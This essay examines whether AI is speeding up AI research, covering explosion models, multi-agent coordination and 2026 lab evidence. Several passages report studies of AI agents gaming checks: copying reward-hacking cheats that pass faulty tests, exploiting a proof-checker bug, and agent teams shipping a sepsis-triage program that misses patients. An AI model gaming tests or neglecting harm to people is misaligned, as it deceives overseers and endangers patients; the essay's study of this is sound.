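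Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives a reason to expect slower growth. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he describes the likely future as a "global brain", a worldwide network in which people and AI exchange data and ideas and make up for each other's weaknesses.

Heylighen accepts that AI can make its own software more efficient. But a system can't learn about the world by working on itself, just as a person who only reflects and never tests an idea soon stops learning. Language models improved so quickly because they absorbed what billions of people had found out over thousands of years. They have now taken in most of it, so rereading it will teach them less and less. New knowledge has to come from observation and experiment, which Heylighen thinks people do best with the help of AI, robots and instruments. Some things will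 stay unpredictable anyway. No intelligence could forecast exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has the data.

This argument is convincing about crime but less so about AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. Heylighen himself lists coding among the tasks where more computing power greatly improves performance.

The argument also shows only that *somebody* has to observe the world. People with instruments do this today, but the argument doesn't rule out AI systems with robots and laboratories doing more of it. A global brain also doesn't have to develop steadily. Heylighen titled an earlier paper on the subject *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*.

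### A population that grows 25-fold a year

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could grow fast without a single dominant mind. They treat AI as a population of researchers and ask how fast it grows. They estimate that the computing power in the largest training runs rises about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. Together these increase "effective" training power more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could use all of this gain to make models of the same ability that need less computing power, and so run ten times as many on the same computers. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the AI population would grow about 25-fold a year.

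The number of human researchers, adjusted for quality, grows by at most 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster, because it rises 25-fold a year, which is an increase of 2,400 percent. The gap is smaller but still enormous if we count doublings instead. AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort once every 18 years, so AI effort grows about 80 times as fast.

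They imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, in a world with about ten million human researchers. The table shows what would follow at their current rate and at the 5-fold rate in their conservative scenario.

| | Human researchers | AI researchers, 5-fold growth | AI researchers, 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| After 1 year | 10.4 million | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
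| After 2 years | 10.8 million | 2.5 million | 63 million |
| After 3 years | 11.2 million | 12.5 million | 1.6 billion |

Much of the argument depends on the first row, which assumes that AI can already do nearly all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know when that will happen, though they think it fairly likely within years. The argument also requires growth to continue past that point. They expect physical limits, such as electricity supply, to stop the growth of training runs after roughly another 10,000-fold increase. In the conservative scenario, training runs have already stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own software.

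More researchers don't bring proportionally more progress, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with the same kind of growth model that Jones used. In their model, if research effort grows 5-fold a year for ten years, it multiplies about ten million times, but technology improves only about 50-fold. Yet at the present rate of progress, that improvement would take more than 300 years. Skeptics are right that research has steeply diminishing returns, but the growth in effort may be large enough to outweigh them.

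The calculation's weakest assumption is that millions of researchers can work in parallel. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic rule, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort because the work that can be shared out gets used up. Under this rule, ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, which is still enough for a century of progress in a decade. But the rule leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included. Whether the result is an explosion could therefore depend on how well huge numbers of AI researchers can divide up their work.

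### Google DeepMind's routes and obstacles

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts on virtually any task. The experts get ten years to work on the task, and the system must beat them in a tenth of that time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. The system may itself consist of millions of copies, so the definition applies equally to a society of agents and a single machine.

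Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all proceed at once. Developers could keep adding computing power and data, or they could find a fundamentally new design. Many agents could form an organization far more capable than any of them, such as a fully automated company. Or AI could improve itself. Self-improvement can also be social: when specialists do a job with fewer resources, the group can use what it saves to support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm for his food. They don't know how much AI would gain from specialization, because today's agent groups specialize little and mostly save time by working in parallel.

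AI organizations could also avoid some of the layers of management that human organizations need. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would help with a problem Hanson complains about, that bad news rarely reaches the top of a company.

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles, each with something that might offset it.

| Obstacle | What might offset it |
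|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI produces |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI and better efficiency |
| Today's kind of neural network isn't enough | New designs |
| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers |
| AI can't form truly new concepts | Groups of agents, or learning from the physical world |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work fast enough | AI that writes and marks the tests |
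| People decide to slow AI down | Competition between companies and countries |

They consider the size of each of these obstacles an open question. On the fourth, they discuss the finding that chip research needed 18 times as much effort to keep progress steady over several decades. A company could probably run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But this would increase only the thinking, because factories and instruments can't be multiplied that quickly.

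Of the seven problems, only grading clearly gets worse because AI is a society. One system that exploits a flaw in a test is a minor problem, but when thousands of systems learn from one another, the exploit can spread.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Mathematics provides dramatic evidence about large groups of AI agents. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent running nonstop.

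This is strong evidence against the idea that a group must work at a human pace. The agents took less than four days to settle a question that mathematicians had tried to settle for decades. The result also supports Evans and colleagues, because the agents depended on mathematics that people had built up over centuries. How much the agents relied on the latest human work is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

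People also remained useful. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. AI helped them a great deal, so they were the kind of mixed team that Evans and colleagues have in mind. The team wasn't slow, as its proof came less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's result.

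We don't know how much the agents gained from their numbers. If 1 percent of the work had to be done in sequence, Amdahl's law implies that 10,000 agents were only about 99 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have finished in about a year, and a thousand agents in about four days, roughly as long as the 10,000 took. Somebody would have to repeat the search with fewer agents to measure the actual gain.

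Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof, so an agent can use another agent's result without having to trust it. Most other work can't be checked this way.

### What coordination costs

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams given the same amount of computation, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than one agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. A team has to split its computation among its members, and each member has to condense what it knows into messages. Boeing's airliner and Microsoft's imaginary game of Go differ in the same way as these two tasks.

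How the agents were organized also mattered. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured mistakes multiplying about 17-fold when agents worked separately, but only about 4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise finds that efficiency doesn't rise in proportion to the number of agents, and that structured coordination limits the overhead. Both studies mainly examine how to use a given amount of computing. But if the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold a year, a team can waste half of it and still get more done than the year before.

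A team can also finish its work and produce something nobody wanted. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the builder had to either miss more cases or exceed the budget.

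A team of one manager and eight programmers chose money much more often than a single agent running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so better models don't reliably make better teams.

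Srinivasan and colleagues trace the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent was responsible for one piece of the program, and often none of them ran the whole program to see whether patients would die. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

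Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best. Human organizations have long struggled with this problem, but here the remedy took a few lines of instructions. The problem seems unlikely to slow AI progress much. The teams hadn't failed at everything, since a program that treats fewer patients costs less. An AI laboratory staffed by such teams might move just as fast while giving less attention to the damage.

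Cheating could be a stronger limit on an AI society's growth. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

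In Henrich's model of culture, a group improves because its members copy whoever does best. Vaid's agents copied whoever scored best on a test, but the scores didn't correctly identify who had done best. A society of AI researchers that copied high-scoring methods could use a great deal of computing power getting better at passing bad tests. Its progress would then depend on how quickly somebody could find and fix the bad tests, no matter how many agents it had.

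But the cheating seems to depend on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and Vaid mentions another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but mainly before the system had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82 percent when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

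This can happen even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents tried to prove hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. But some agents exposed the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and then staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it, which is a good argument for the institutions that Evans and colleagues want to build.

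### Waiting for people

In a society of people and AIs, the people will probably be the slowest members. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. If technology alone sped up, it would be as though everybody were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

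Evans and colleagues insist that people will stay involved, with humans and AI systems checking one another. If they are right, human judgment could keep the whole society's growth fairly gradual. For example, if a group of agents needs four days to design an improvement and people need ten days to review it, making the agents a hundred times faster would shorten the process only from 14 days to about ten. But being a society doesn't force its members to wait for the review, and a rival with equally fast agents that skipped it would finish in about an hour.

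## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Other leading AI companies also use AI heavily to build AI, so we can begin to check the argument against what has happened. If AI is one more tool in a gradual collective process, heavy use of it should leave the trend of AI progress roughly unchanged. But if better AI is increasingly speeding up the research that improves it, progress should rise above the trend by more than extra money, staff and computing power can explain.

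Both predictions are hard to test. Chip-makers needed 18 times as much research effort to keep their progress steady, so an AI that did the work of thousands of extra researchers might only keep a laboratory on its old trend. A steady trend would therefore show only that AI's help hasn't outweighed the growing difficulty of research. A laboratory could also rise above its trend because it bought more chips.

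### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

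This is what Chollet's argument predicts, but the test isn't very sensitive. Suppose the 12 percent of changes that needed no human used to take 12 percent of the working time and now take none. If everything else goes at its old speed, the whole job goes only 14 percent faster. An index that normally gains 15 points a year would then gain about one extra point in six months, which would be hard to notice. The 88 percent figure is also a share of changes, not of hours, so a change that used to take a programmer a day still counts as needing a human if the programmer now spends ten minutes steering it.

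On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, who called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains but did not claim that the process runs by itself. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help DeepMind's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. The company released four versions of Gemini 4 in the five weeks from 13 October to 18 November, a much faster pace than before.

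Both statements may be true. AI could have become a major input to research while the index stayed on its earlier trend, or its effect could have grown after the period the October figures covered. But "a major factor" isn't a measurement, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence because it includes an index and a count of code changes.

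### More code, but how much more research?

Outside the AI companies, AI has increased coding activity much more than the output of finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

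By Amdahl's law, if coding goes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a 30 percent rise in releases implies that coding makes up roughly 36 percent of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. The real shares will vary, since the 180 percent increase is the top of the range and programmers may use AI to write code that they wouldn't otherwise have written. Still, the gap between activity and releases points to the kind of bottleneck that skeptics expect.

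Work other than coding may slow AI research less than it slows commercial software. A company that sells an app has to design it, test it on customers and persuade people to install it. A researcher often needs code only to run an experiment, and the result is useful even if nobody outside the laboratory sees the program. But the researcher has to wait for computers to run the experiment.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added about eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) that this probably makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. In one simple model that gives such a result, research depends equally on code and on everything else, and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other.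 Eight times as much code then produces about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight).

Kwa says that others at METR disagree. A commenter considers the case where code can't substitute for other work. If other work took half of a researcher's time before AI, even instant coding would let the researcher do at most twice as much of everything, including useful code. An eightfold rise in code would then have to include a lot that adds little. Alternatively, people may be testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

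Counting code is also a poor way to judge its quality. METR's *Notes* summarizes a March 2026 study of code changes written by AI systems that were recent at the time. Roughly half of the changes that passed a standard automatic test would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is even less reliable. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown only shows how well early-2025 tools worked for those programmers, but their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

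A large reported productivity gain can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim that Anthropic's model Mythos had made its staff four times as productive. Taken literally, this means the company would do equally well without any AI if its technical employees did all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who writes code four times as fast gains much less than that overall if meetings take as long as before.

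### Has Anthropic doubled its speed?

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from METR's outside investigation of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential material. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

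According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the estimate covers well-specified tasks. AI may be improving more slowly at work with vague goals, such as deciding which research question deserves a year's effort.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together.

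The impression Anthropic gives of how much AI has sped up its research can depend a lot on wording. By Brinsa's account, the company said publicly in August that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. A confidential version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

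Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a factor of two. The company crosses it when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, AI is a plausible cause, and computing power or other inputs don't explain the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the hidden material.

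Reasoning models are a good rival explanation for the faster pace. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous writer on language models, points out that the best scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which it trained heavily with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they too began to rise about twice as fast.

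So each company sped up once, by a similar amount. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI programmers, because they weren't good enough yet. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

This explanation fits some other evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of capability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which didn't speed up, came from a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't emphasized.

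The two explanations also predict different curves. A new training method could raise the rate of progress once, and the scores would then follow a steeper straight line. If AI's help is the cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the AI gets better. According to nostalgebraist, the scores rose in roughly straight lines both before and after the change, but they are sparse and noisy, and a gentle curve can look straight in a year of data.

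A larger model can also cause a jump that looks like acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores with a one-time jump at Mythos, which belongs to a larger class of models than its predecessors. The scores then fit a line that is 1.63 times as steep after the jump as before. This supports METR's argument that a jump alone couldn't explain the scores, since some acceleration remains. But if the jump came from the model's larger size, it will recur only if Anthropic keeps making such increases in size.

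Revenue growth has sped up as well. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year all along and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rose partly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The table shows the same effect with two imaginary companies that each grow at a constant rate.

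| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company growing 3.5-fold a year | 10 | 35 | 123 | 429 |
| Company growing 10-fold a year | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 11 | 45 | 223 | 1,429 |
| Growth of the total over the year | | 4.1-fold | 4.9-fold | 6.4-fold |

The total accelerates every year, although neither company does. Acceleration across the AI industry is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop unless individual companies are also accelerating. METR's assessment is valuable partly because it follows one company over time.

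### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, which is typically a word or part of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text that it hasn't seen before. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the token that actually comes first, *p*₂ to the second and so on, its loss over *n* tokens is

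−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, another way to express loss, would be 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, as if they were choosing at random among that many tokens. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve problems and to be a helpful assistant.

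OpenAI reported 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the probability the models assign to the right token typically rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17 percent a year since. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

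The ratio is large in large part because the loss fell so little before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If the loss had fallen by 0.05 a year in the earlier period, still a slow pace, the recent rate would be only about three times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

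*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives a plausible explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to make larger pretraining runs work. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph, it finished a model that one of its leaders described as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before. People could have done nearly all of this research. The rapid fall should slow once OpenAI reaches the point where steady progress would have taken it.

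The measurement could also be partly misleading. OpenAI says its sample of unseen code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries the shape of the graph might be an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more exceptional. But the token change happened in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

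The pattern is weaker at Anthropic and in other measures. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different samples, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss.

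This mismatch is possible because a model can become much more capable while its loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Loss may also be improving quickly now while gains from reinforcement learning slow down, in which case the capability index would show no change. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and that using it well can improve test results when loss barely changes.

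The loss figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. That forecast doesn't explain the fall in loss so far.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

Forecasts changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In February, a METR note had described a simple model in which AI does 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance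 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Using that estimate to predict when superintelligence will arrive also requires an assumption about whether the speed-up will grow. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, suppose that progress is now twice as fast as before, and that its speed doubles again each time it covers what used to take a year. The first such year of progress takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and the whole infinite series takes one year. If the speed instead stays at twice the old rate, the next twelve months bring only two years' worth of progress.

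The doubling at Anthropic fits both of these futures. To tell them apart, we would need to know the returns parameter, which measures how much each gain in capability speeds up the next. We can't get that from a single estimate of the speed-up, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he had argued that improving software takes computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and that AI still lacked abilities people rely on, such as carrying out long projects independently.

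Since then AI has become much better at long projects, so that second reason is somewhat weaker. But AI research still needs experiments, and a laboratory that doubled its pace while its supply of chips grew rapidly hasn't shown that it could do so with a fixed supply. Erdil's 20 percent chance of an explosion within about two years is also substantial.

Chollet has also come to expect human-level AI sooner, without endorsing an intelligence explosion. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC puzzles, which Chollet had designed to test how well a machine handles unfamiliar problems. He called the result a step change in AI capabilities, and in 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from about ten years to about five. This doesn't contradict his 2017 essay, because human-level AI could arrive soon and contribute to science while scientific progress remains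 gradual.

Chollet's claim that progress stays linear is now easier to test. It will look right if AI does most of the research at several laboratories and progress at each stays on its old trend for years, as Google DeepMind's index did until October. Anthropic's record is already some evidence against the claim, unless a late start with reasoning models or a larger supply of chips explains that record.

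### How to isolate AI's contribution

Growth in computing power is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computing power makes up two thirds of research input. In that case, tripling computing power raises research input 2.1-fold even if labour doesn't change. That alone could produce a speed-up as large as the one at Anthropic, at least until ideas became harder to find. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, and the company can spend much of that money on chips. It could help by reporting how many research staff it has and how much computing power it uses for experiments, for training and for running AIs that do research. It would need to report figures from 2024 or earlier too, because any laboratory's inputs were also growing before it sped up.

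In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Everyone uses eight chips, so each new record comes from a better method rather than more hardware. METR has sorted the contributions by whether they came from humans or AI agents. According to *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, one breakthrough came with the third record and a similarly deep idea came only with the 58th, so contestants hadn't found all the important ideas at the start.

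The contest is a limited guide to what happens at the leading laboratories. A winning idea may have been in an AI agent's training data, the records don't include failed attempts, and a method that helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one thousands of times larger. Tests of ability are also limited, because they keep becoming too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

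A laboratory could learn more by running a version of Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which Intel's engineers have to use ten-year-old computers. It could randomly assign some research teams to use only last year's AI models for three months, with the same staff and computing budget as the other teams. If those teams found improvements 5 percent more slowly, the past year's progress in AI would have added little to the speed of research. If they found them half as fast, that progress would have doubled the speed of research, and the laboratory could repeat the experiment a year later to see whether the next year's progress did the same.
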